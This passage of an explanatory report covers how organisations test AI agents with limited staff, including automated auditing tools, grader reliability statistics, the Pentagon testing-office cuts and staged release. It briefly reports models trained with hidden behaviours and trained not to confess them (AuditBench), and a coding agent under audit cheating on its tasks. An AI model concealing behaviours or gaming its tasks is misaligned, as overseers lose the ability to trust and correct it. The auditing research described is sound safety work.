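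Later in 2026, Anthropic released a third version of Petri, which incorporates Bloom, and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Meridian Labs' add-on, *Petri Dish*, runs the model inside the coding software that customers use, with its real instructions and tools. *ProbeAgent* (2026) turns benchmark tasks into new tests that a program can grade. It checks both the grader and a sample solution before counting a failure against the agent, which should catch many broken tests.

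An audit that finds nothing is still only weak evidence that there is nothing to find. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 models with deliberately hidden behaviours, which an automated investigator tries to uncover. The investigator's success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behaviour in, and behaviours were harder to find when the models were also trained not to confess them. Developers who audit a new model don't know how hard its hidden behaviours, if any, would be to find.

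### People and programs as testers

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares manual and automated red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) on the same security challenges. Automated methods succeeded more often on most challenges, especially where systematic exploration helped. People working by hand sometimes did better on challenges that needed a creative or new approach. If the more skilled testers were also more likely to automate, their skill explains some of the advantage.

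*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why it is difficult to compare human testers with programs. Human testers range from beginners to experts, so their average can understate how good the best of them are. Programs often make orders of magnitude more attempts, so success per attempt is a poor measure. For a shop with few staff, a better measure might be different confirmed faults per hour of staff time, including the time spent reading results. A clerk who finds three faults in a morning may be more useful than a program that finds 400 versions of one fault overnight.

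In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them. They also rarely drew on research about users. That is a missed opportunity, since a program may never produce a clerk's story about a family that shares an account, though it can easily generate 1,000 variations once it is given the story.

### Failures that exist only in the simulator

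The main objection to searching for edge cases is that the search will exploit mistakes in the simulator. It is rewarded for any failure, and an unrealistic pedestrian or an inconsistent tool may be the easiest way to cause one. Staff could then spend weeks fixing problems that no customer would have.

This happened in the ACAS X simulations, where pilots received no early warning of nearby traffic. Real pilots do, so some of the sudden manoeuvres were even less likely than the simulator implied. Koren and colleagues used a simulated pedestrian who on average held course whatever the car did. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reports fewer collisions with a more realistic pedestrian than with the default one in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Rewarding likely paths doesn't fully solve the problem, because the probabilities come from the same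 simulator. If the simulator gives too high a probability to pedestrians leaping into the road, the search will favour paths in which they do.

It is best to treat each failure as a lead that staff still have to check. They can start by scoring how plausible the failure is, preferably with information from outside the simulator. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, for example, uses a mix of tool faults based on reported incidents.

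*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) used the same kind of real-or-simulated comparison for audits of coding agents as OpenAI did for its replayed coding tasks. The judge mistook the audit for the real transcript 4.6% of the time when Petri's auditor made everything up, and 32.8% of the time when the auditor worked from real instructions, tool definitions and code. The model under test cheated on its tasks about as often in both cases, which suggests that unrealistic details were not the main cause of the cheating. But with only 50 audits in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

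Staff can use plausibility scores to decide which failures to check first, but a low score is not a good reason to discard a failure. Kissane and colleagues found that the judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when the user had asked for something harmful.

The next step is to reproduce the failure in a better environment. If a search with invented tool replies finds a double refund, the shop can try to reproduce it with the real order software and invented customers. If the order software rejects the second payment, the agent's retry is harmless for now, but it will matter if the shop changes that software. Aviation goes further by testing in real flights. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), the ACAS Xa version went through two major developmental flight tests and a nine-month evaluation in flights across the United States. But test pilots fly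 only a few scripted encounters and must always keep a safe distance, so they can't reproduce the worst cases that a search finds.

Once staff have confirmed a failure, they should keep it as a permanent test. For ACAS X, saving the simulator's random seeds was enough to replay an encounter exactly. The shop needs to save the records, the customer's messages, and the fault and its timing, and even then the agent may respond differently each time. If it pays twice in one run out of ten, staff need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. They should also keep a few variations of the case out of training, to check that a later version can handle more than the original case of Marta's coat.

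## What staff shortages do to test coverage

Running a saved test 29 times takes the shop a few minutes of computing, but people do most of the other work. They have to write the scenario, get realistic records and permission to use them, judge the results that a program can't grade, confirm that a fix works, and approve the release. A condition is covered only when all of these jobs are done, so coverage depends on whoever has the least time to spare.

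Suppose three people prepare the next release. A clerk who knows the refund rules writes the scenarios and judges unclear results, an engineer builds the records and confirms fixes, and a manager signs off. With invented figures:

| Person | Hours per new condition | Hours free before release | Conditions they can finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 5 | 40 | 8 |
| Engineer | 5 | 80 | 16 |
| Manager | ½ | 10 | 20 |

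The shop can cover eight new conditions. A second engineer or ten times the computing power wouldn't change that number, but a second clerk would double it. If the clerk leaves and the engineer takes over the clerk's work, which takes the engineer twice as long, each condition takes 15 hours and the shop covers five. The engineer will probably also get some verdicts wrong.

More computing power can make the staff shortage worse by producing more false alarms to review. If an automated grader raises 300 false alarms in 300,000 tests, reading them at two minutes each takes ten hours. At the same rate, the false alarms from three million tests would take 100 hours to read, which is more than the 40 hours the clerk has.

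### Which conditions drop out first

Which test conditions a team leaves out depends on which job is short of people. If nobody has time to write scenarios, the team reuses the list from the last release and misses whatever has changed since, such as a new courier. If nobody has time to get data and permissions, the team leaves out conditions that depend on someone else's systems, such as a bank rejecting a refund two days later.

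When too few people are available to judge results, teams favour tests that a program can grade. The shop would keep checking refund amounts but might stop checking whether the agent's explanation misled the customer. When staff have little time to confirm fixes, they rerun only the conversation that failed and skip variations of it. A shortage of people to sign off on the release doesn't cut any tests, but the system may be released with known failures because nobody with enough authority has looked at them.

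The coverage figure can stay at 100% throughout, since it doesn't count conditions that nobody listed.

Language models can take over some of this work, including writing scenarios and grading answers, and their training covers a lot about subjects such as consumer law. But somebody still has to describe the shop's unwritten practices to them and give them access to the bank's test system. At the Vietnamese bank where a rule dropped the accents from customers' names, no number of extra tests with unaccented names would have exposed the fault.

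### The Pentagon's weapons-testing office

The US Department of Defense's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of whether weapons work under realistic combat conditions. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. The military services have their own test teams, while the office approves test plans, reviews results and reports to Congress.

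In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions, which the law didn't require and which slowed the delivery of weapons. The memo says the cuts will save more than $300 million a year, and it ends contractor support within seven days. Hegseth later made the case more broadly in a speech quoted by Military Times (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is reasonable in principle, because soldiers who wait two years for a better weapon are in danger in the meantime, but whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much risk the cuts add. In a letter, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that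 the department had given no analysis of that risk by May 2026.

Figures for the staff cut at the Pentagon's testing office differ because they cover different groups of staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted authorised civilian posts, which fell 76%, from 126 to 30. Only 106 of the 126 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The press figure at the time was a 52% fall, from 94 people to 45, including military staff. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) breaks the 94 down into 82 civilians and 12 service members, and the 45 are 30 civilians and 15 service members.

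The two counts of civilians working in the office still differ by 24. Some of those 24 may have been military service employees on loan to the office, who were sent back separately under the memo. Neither count includes contractors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) reports that between 100 and 200 contractors were ordered out. Adding them to the press figures gives a staff reduction of roughly 77% to 85%, which is probably the best guide to how much working capacity the office lost at first.

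The office later regained some posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the report of June 30, gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
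| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 45, which matches the press figure only by coincidence, because these are all civilian posts. The May column adds up to 89. The other 37 posts were presumably in two directorates that the office abolished, one of which covered emerging technologies. Cyber assessment recovered almost completely while land warfare stayed at about a quarter of its former size, so an average would hide where the shortage is worst.

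The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had been between 237 and 266 in the previous four years. The cuts don't explain all of this, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and in other cases the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Even with the shorter list and the regained posts, the load rose from about 2.1 programmes per civilian post to 3.8. (This is a rough measure, since the posts include administrative staff and leave out the contractors who used to help.)

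The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. Contractors had historically filled such gaps, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, which campaigns against the cuts. The memo had removed the contractors too.

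The office's other work suffered too. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit contractor, managed the office's raw test data, so ending its contract disrupted access to the data for about two months. That made it harder for officers to take over programmes from colleagues who had left. They also had fewer secure rooms for classified work. The office also lost deputy directors who ranked roughly level with a two-star general. Warren's letter quotes GAO's finding that these senior staff had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes. A general may find a warning easier to ignore when it comes from a more junior official.

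Coverage looks thinnest where the law requires the least oversight. As of February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition, which the law doesn't explicitly require the office to oversee. Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to increase oversight of these programmes. Officers worried that the military services could use the fast track to avoid some tests. The low share is consistent with the office dropping optional work first when it loses staff, but one count from after the cuts can't show whether the share was higher before them.

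The office can also keep a programme on the list but review only some of its tests. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* found that several prominent programmes were listed for review of live-fire tests only. Those tests measure how much damage a weapon does or withstands, while operational tests assess whether troops can use it effectively in combat.

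All this is good evidence that the office can check less, but much weaker evidence that faulty weapons have reached troops. GAO reports that the officers think the risk of "undocumented operational shortfalls" has risen, but Military Times notes that the finding includes no confirmed case. The officers know the work best, but they also have an interest in a larger office. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cuts might make the office's second opinions worse without affecting safety.

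The lack of a confirmed case is not very reassuring either, because an office with fewer people will document fewer shortfalls. Outsiders also have less information now, because by the end of July 2026 the office had taken its unclassified annual reports off its public website. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said the reports were removed because foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of US military weaknesses from them.

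### What the case has to do with AI

The office tests weapons in general, and GAO's summary, covering letter and staffing tables don't discuss AI, but testing an AI system needs the same kinds of people. It can also take a lot of specialist work. The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out the office's rules for AI-enabled weapons, requires an independent test set that the developers never see and that shares no examples with their data. The set has to represent real operations, include erroneous inputs and unfamiliar conditions, and become more comprehensive over time. Even if a computer generates the examples, somebody who knows the missions has to decide whether they are representative.

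Under the manual, the office is also responsible for approving exceptions to these rules, but only for systems on its oversight list. If any of the programmes that left the list use AI, they have lost that check. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until methods for testing them mature, so the office also needs staff who can write the part that covers them.

Automation may make up for some of the losses. In her letter, Warren asks how the office will measure its performance, including on any duties that automation and AI take over. But the military's plans to modernise its testing, which GAO reviewed in December 2025, call for highly skilled workforces as well as digital engineering tools, so the office may need both.

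### How common shortages are

Surveys suggest that shortages are common in neighbouring fields. ISACA (2026), a professional association for technology governance and security, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals in its worldwide community for *State of Privacy 2026*. The median privacy team had shrunk from eight people in 2025 to five, though this could partly reflect a change in who answered. Technical roles were understaffed according to 47% of respondents, and legal and compliance roles according to 37%. To address shortages, 48% reported training people from other jobs and 36% reported greater use of contractors or consultants. The Pentagon's office could not turn to contractors, at least at first, because it had been ordered to end contractor support.

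The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) comes from the IAPP, another professional association, and Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. Its survey, which more than 670 people in 45 countries answered in spring 2024, is older but closer to the subject. When asked about challenges in delivering AI governance, 37% chose "not enough AI resources". A chart shows that 31% chose a shortage of qualified AI professionals, although the report's summary gives the share who had trouble finding them as 23.5%. A larger share, 49%, chose a lack of understanding of AI and its underlying technologies, which hiring more people would fix only if the new staff had that knowledge.

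These percentages measure reported shortages, not missed failures, and they cover privacy and governance staff more broadly than people who test AI. A team that feels understaffed may still catch more serious faults than one that doesn't. ISACA also found that 14% of respondents' organisations had a material privacy breach in the past year, but its summary doesn't compare breaches by team size. That comparison would be more informative than either figure alone, though it could be skewed because larger teams may work for companies with more data to lose.

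### Testing time at OpenAI

A company can also reduce coverage by giving the same testers less time. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report, based on eight OpenAI staff and outside testers, that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Testers found some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). A week might not have been enough to find those capabilities without many more testers.

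OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure*. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints, or intermediate versions of a model, instead of the later version it would release. OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Even if so, some tests need repeating on the final version, as with any retrained model. When the publication Obsolete asked about the shorter testing times, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for dealing with severe risks.

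OpenAI's argument for automation has merit, since replaying 100,000 conversations in a few days can reveal more about common failures than months of testing by hand. Automation helps less when a tester notices something odd, needs a week to understand it and then wants to try something else. OpenAI's replay work since 2025 has improved automated testing, but outside testers can still have very little time. Apollo Research, for example, had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, though that doesn't show how long OpenAI's own staff spent on the model.

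### Government evaluators

Government testers could in principle make up for short testing periods at companies, but the American ones have few resources. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the US Commerce Department, assesses the safety of new AI models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, says the center is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

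These budgets limit how many people the centre can employ. If each person cost $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Those 40 would have to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and everything else the centre tests, for every major developer. With eight times the money, the British institute can presumably afford several specialists in a field where the American centre has one.

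The centre has also lost people. It hired a director in April and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now also acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Supporters think this could bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. The centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't tell which tests it still runs or whether the departures have left any subject without a specialist.

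## Dividing limited staff time among tests

A shop that can't hire before its next release can still choose what its staff spend their time on. Suppose it assigns a clerk, an engineer and a customer-service supervisor to testing for 30 hours a week each during the last four weeks before release. That makes 3 × 30 × 4 = 360 hours.

### Ranking the conditions

The team starts by ranking the conditions on its list. Severity is what one failure costs, exposure is how many conversations a day involve the condition, and uncertainty is how high the failure rate could be given the tests so far. Multiplying them gives a daily loss that the team can't yet rule out. With invented figures:

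| Condition | Conversations a day | Cost of a failure | Failure rate not ruled out | Possible loss a day | Hours to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to a new bank account | 4 | $1,000 | 50% | $2,000 | no convincing test |
| Order paid partly by gift card | 100 | $40 | 50% | $2,000 | 20 |
| Explanation of return rights | 3,000 | $5 | 10% | $1,500 | 60 |
| Timeout after a refund | 20 | $80 | 5% | $80 | 10 |
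| Question about order status | 8,000 | $1 | 0.3% | $24 | 5 |

The 5% and 0.3% figures are upper bounds on the failure rate after 60 and 1,000 failure-free tests, respectively. The 50% is a deliberately pessimistic guess for untested conditions.

Dividing the possible loss by the hours gives $100 an hour for gift-card orders, $25 for explanations, $8 for timeouts and about $5 for order status, so the team works in that order. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly argues that people should choose which model outputs to review based on how likely an output is to be wrong, whether anybody can do something about it, how much harm it would do and how much the review costs. In the paper's test, though, ranking by risk alone did almost as well on one of the two measures.

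Multiplying the size of a loss by how often it happens treats one $2,000 loss like 2,000 losses of $1. Staff should therefore judge separately any failure that could injure somebody or bankrupt the shop. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also ties the amount of testing to what has changed. A new model provider might call for the full set of tests, while a small change to the instructions might need only part of it.

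### Removing permissions and automating definite checks

The bank-account condition is at the top of the table, but the team can't test it well because fraudsters try a new story when one fails. The team can instead remove the agent's permission and have it pass these requests to a clerk. Four requests a day at ten minutes each would take 40 minutes of the clerk's time. The engineer should make the refund tool reject new accounts, since an agent can break a written instruction. A script can then confirm that the tool rejects them, which is much easier than testing whether the agent can recognize a fraudster.

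Next, the engineer automates every check with a definite answer, such as whether the refund had the right amount. These checks should read the database and the log, because Red Hat's model grader contradicted the database more than half the time. Once written, they can run on every conversation without anyone reading it.

Staff can then spend their time on the severe cases and those where the right verdict is unclear. One example is an agent that promises something the policy forbids. The promise changes no database record and can be worded in many ways.

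### What a grader leaves for people to read

The team simulates 200,000 conversations and has a language model, grader A, look for forbidden promises. Suppose the agent makes one in 10,000 conversations, or 20 in all. Grader A has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it catches 90% of the failures, and it wrongly flags 2% of the good conversations:

- real failures flagged: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- false alarms: 199,980 × 0.02 ≈ 4,000

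Finding 18 failures requires reading about 4,018 transcripts. At six minutes each, that takes 402 hours, more than the team has in total.

Almost all of that time goes to false alarms. Halving the false-alarm rate would save 200 hours, while raising the sensitivity to 95% would find one more failure. A short-staffed team should therefore usually reduce false alarms first, unless a single missed failure would be a disaster.

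One way to do this is to pass the 4,018 flagged conversations to another model, grader B, and read only those that it flags too. If grader B also has 90% sensitivity, has a 5% false-alarm rate and makes its mistakes independently, it flags about 16 of the 18 failures and 200 of the 4,000 false alarms. Reading those 216 cases takes 22 hours. Grader B misses two of the failures, which brings the total missed to four out of 20.

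The team may also want to know what grader A missed. Reading 1,000 of the 195,982 unflagged conversations takes 100 hours. If none contains a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate among the unflagged conversations is about 0.3%, so there could still be about 590 missed failures. Under the assumptions here there are only two, and the sample has a 1% chance of including either. Such an audit can show that the grader hasn't missed a common failure, but it is very unlikely to find rare ones. In the same 100 hours, the team could read all of the roughly 980 unflagged conversations about part-gift-card orders, where it has more reason to expect failures.

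Staff can measure the grader's sensitivity faster by planting failures in transcripts than by looking for real ones. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) says that a usable estimate takes about 100 confirmed positives, and that people have to read about 1,000 transcripts to collect them if 10% of transcripts contain one. If only one in 10,000 did, the shop would have to read a million. The clerk can instead edit 100 good transcripts so that the agent makes a forbidden promise. If the grader catches 90 of them, its sensitivity on failures of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. Planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones, so the clerk should copy the wording of any real ones on record.

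### When the graders share errors

The 22 hours depend on grader B making its mistakes independently. Language models often don't.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and compared the answers with those of 100 people per item. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes for k judges:

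k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never take the panel beyond about 2.6 votes.

If the false alarms of the shop's two graders were correlated as strongly, the share of good conversations that both wrongly flag would be

0.02 × 0.05 + 0.39 × √(0.02 × 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.013

With independent graders it would be 0.001. About 2,600 cases would remain, and reading them would take 260 hours. This is only an illustration, because Kohli's judges were wrong about 30% of the time on a quite different task. But Mohl and colleagues' results on agent transcripts also suggest that graders' errors are correlated. When they looked for answers that a benchmark had leaked to the agent, one grader wrongly flagged 16% of the good transcripts and another 5%. A rule that roughly required both to object wrongly flagged 4%, five times the rate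 expected if their errors were independent.

The team will notice shared false alarms before it spends time on them, because it can count what remains after grader B's check. Shared misses are harder to notice. If both graders classify a friendly promise such as "I'm sure we can sort that out" as harmless, grader B won't flag it when it searches the conversations that grader A passed, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

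Choosing a different model doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of automated judge and found that they were wrong on the same cases, so chaining them gained little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. The shop should avoid graders from the same family as its agent and prefer a second check that uses different evidence, such as a rule that compares dates and amounts in the agent's messages with the order.

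### How well graders agree with experts

When failures are rare, the percentage of cases in which an automated grader and a person gave the same verdict is a poor measure of the grader, though reports often lead with it. Grader A judges 98% of the shop's conversations correctly, but a grader that never flagged anything would judge about 99.99% correctly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the share of failures caught and the share of good outputs flagged, using examples that were not used to develop the grader.

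Measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for agreement by chance. They are 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The correction makes a big difference in recent studies, many of which concern mental health because mistakes there are so serious:

- Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, compared Claude Sonnet 5.5 with clinicians on simulated chats with teenagers. It matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of 612 judgments, but most of those concerned whether a criterion applied at all. On the 58 that rated an actual response, alpha was 0.66.
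- In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a grader agreed with two experts and their consensus 78% to 87% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.33 to 0.39.
- *DailySafe* (2026), on everyday conversations with images, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual safety labels in 269 of 300 cases (89.7%), but people checked its verdicts after the fact, which may have made agreement more likely.

Experts also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses with a shared scoring guide. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 0.40 is usually the minimum acceptable value, and it was lowest on suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that each psychiatrist applied a coherent but different clinical philosophy, so averaging their scores would not recover a correct answer.

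Graders can look good when judged against how well experts agree with each other. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between a grader and individual clinicians, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. On suicide risk, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.76 when a grader was added to the clinicians, within 0.01 of the figure for the clinicians alone. A grader that agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other is useful, but both levels of agreement may still be low. The clerk and the supervisor should therefore both label the same 50 conversations and settle their differences in writing before they check any grader.

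Graders were less reliable in the studies closest to a shop's refund policy. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found six graders fairly reliable on violence but unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance. One grader gave the same safety verdict in different languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was 0.09 because it gave nearly every answer the same label. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four specialised safety graders performed close to chance on responses to adversarial attacks.

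Graders may also ignore the shop's own rules. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 graders seldom changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from the one they had learned. Conversely, in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), rewording policies without changing their meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the usual variation between runs. The team can test for both problems in an afternoon by changing the return window from 30 days to 60, which should change verdicts on 45-day returns, and by rephrasing the rule, which shouldn't change any.

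### Combining a few human labels with many automated ones

Some failures are common enough that the shop mainly wants to know their rate. Suppose a grader flags 12% of 20,000 conversations for misleading a customer about return rights. Staff spend 50 hours labeling another 500 conversations, chosen at random. They find misleading explanations in 52. The grader flagged 42 of those 52 conversations and 24 of the other 448.

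Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction from 1978, which for failures is

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.12 − 0.054) / (0.808 − 0.054), or 8.8%.

Prediction-powered inference subtracts the grader's average error from its estimate. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the method as accepting that the grader is biased and measuring the bias with a small set of human labels. In the 500 labelled conversations, the grader flagged 66 and people flagged 52, so the grader overstated the rate by 14/500, or 2.8 percentage points. Subtracting this from the grader's rate of 12.0% gives a corrected estimate of 9.2%.

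The human labels alone would have given 10.4%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a corrected margin of about 2.3 points, as if staff had labelled 670 conversations, which is a modest saving. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a grader is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can cut the human labels needed by more than half.

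Using a poor grader can take more human labels than using none. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, applied the 1978 correction to models grading each other's exam answers. The correction needed fewer human labels than checking a random sample in only 6 of 56 pairings on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when grading GPT-5.5, but it was so poor at telling wrong answers from right ones that correcting its errors would have taken four times as many labels as ignoring its grades.

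Choi and colleagues had more success grouping a model's answers by its stated confidence. With 200 labels divided in proportion to group size, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. When the labels were divided equally among the groups, the typical error rose to 4.6 points.

None of this works for the forbidden promises, because they are too rare. If the team measured grader A's false-alarm rate as 1.9% when it was really 2%, the corrected estimate would be about 250 failures when there were only 20. For rare failures, somebody has to read the flagged cases.

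The team's 360 hours might then go as follows:

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Ranking conditions and agreeing how to judge them | 20 |
| Database checks, records and simulated faults | 90 |
| Scenarios for the top conditions | 40 |
| Planted failures to measure the graders | 20 |
| Cases that both graders flagged | 22 |
| Labels for explanations of return rights | 50 |
| Unflagged conversations in risky conditions | 40 |
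| Confirming fixes | 50 |
| Record and sign-off | 10 |
| Reserve | 18 |

If the graders share errors and leave 2,600 cases to review, the reserved staff time will be far too short to cover them. The team can read a random sample to estimate how many cases are real, or give the agent fixed wording for refunds so that it can't make its own promises.

### Outside testers, shared tests and a narrower product

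The shop can also increase test coverage without adding hours for its own staff, but each way of doing so takes other resources and misses some problems.

| Option | Cost to the shop | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | $15,000 for 100 hours at $150, plus 30 staff hours to brief them | Unwritten practices, and anything they can't access |
| Shared test suite | 20 staff hours to adapt it | Conditions peculiar to the shop, and flaws in the suite |
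| Narrower product | Clerks' time and slower service | Cases the agent doesn't recognise as excluded |

Outside testers bring ideas the team wouldn't have had. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes testers under contract from fully independent ones, who have no conflict of interest and can respond quickly to new problems. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to a model and in what form. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that testers who see only outputs find fewer risks. A team that rents its model may be unable to give testers more than outputs.

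How testers are paid also matters. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare the present market to credit ratings before 2008, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. They want companies to pay into a fund that chooses the tester, and they would bar testers from selling advice to the companies they test. The law doesn't yet go that far. A California law passed in September 2026 lets the state designate independent verifiers but doesn't require anyone to use them. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, but only for large frontier developers.

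Shared test suites save staff time, but their mistakes affect every company that relies on them. Mohl and colleagues confirmed flaws in five widely used benchmarks. In CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, the code that drew the chart often contained the answer, and one task marked "light blue" wrong because the listed answer was "blue". Staff should spend a few hours reading transcripts from a borrowed suite before relying on its scores.

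Limiting what the agent handles works best for conditions that are rare and dangerous, like refunds to new bank accounts. Orders paid partly by gift card are common enough that sending them all to a clerk, at six minutes each, would take ten hours a day. If the agent turned out to handle them well, 20 hours of testing would save that much clerk time in two days.

### Signing off and recording what nobody tested

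In a team of three, the engineer who built the agent will also have to build many of the tests. This is often sensible, since the engineer knows where the agent is weak, but the tests will reflect the engineer's assumptions.

The US National Academies describe the independence of software checks as technical, managerial and financial, and NASA uses much the same division. For the shop, technical independence could mean that the clerk writes 30 test conversations that the engineer doesn't see before the final run, and that the person signing off gets the raw transcripts as well as a summary. For managerial independence, that person needs the authority to delay the release and shouldn't report to whoever promised the date. Financial independence requires a testing budget that the project can't spend on other work when it runs late, and a signatory whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch. The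 shop's head of finance, who has to answer for wrong refunds, might qualify. An independent signatory still needs to understand what is being tested, as officers at the Pentagon's testing office found when they took on programmes outside their expertise, so the head of finance will need the clerk to explain the difficult cases.

The signatory also needs the list of conditions that staff left out of the tests. Kalkar and colleagues would have every verification record name the version, its permitted and excluded uses, its tools and users, and the parts that nobody reviewed, with the limits this places on the conclusion. Two entries in the shop's record might look like this:

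| Not tested | Reason | Expected cases | If it happens | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rejects a refund two days later | No access to the bank's test system | 5 a day | A clerk checks the bank's daily report | Head of finance |
| Photographs of damaged goods | No usable past conversations | 30 a day | The agent passes the case to a clerk | Head of customer service |

Each decision to accept a risk should have an expiry date, and should expire sooner if the shop changes the model or its tools. The person named as accepting the risk should be able to pay for the consequences or stop the release. If the engineer is named in the last column of every row, the people who built the system have accepted the risk on behalf of everyone else.

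## Releasing in stages and deciding when to stop

After the head of finance signs, the shop can still release the new agent in stages, giving it more customers and more authority at each one. If one of the untested conditions in the shop's record causes trouble in an early stage, few customers will be affected.

### From shadow running to full release

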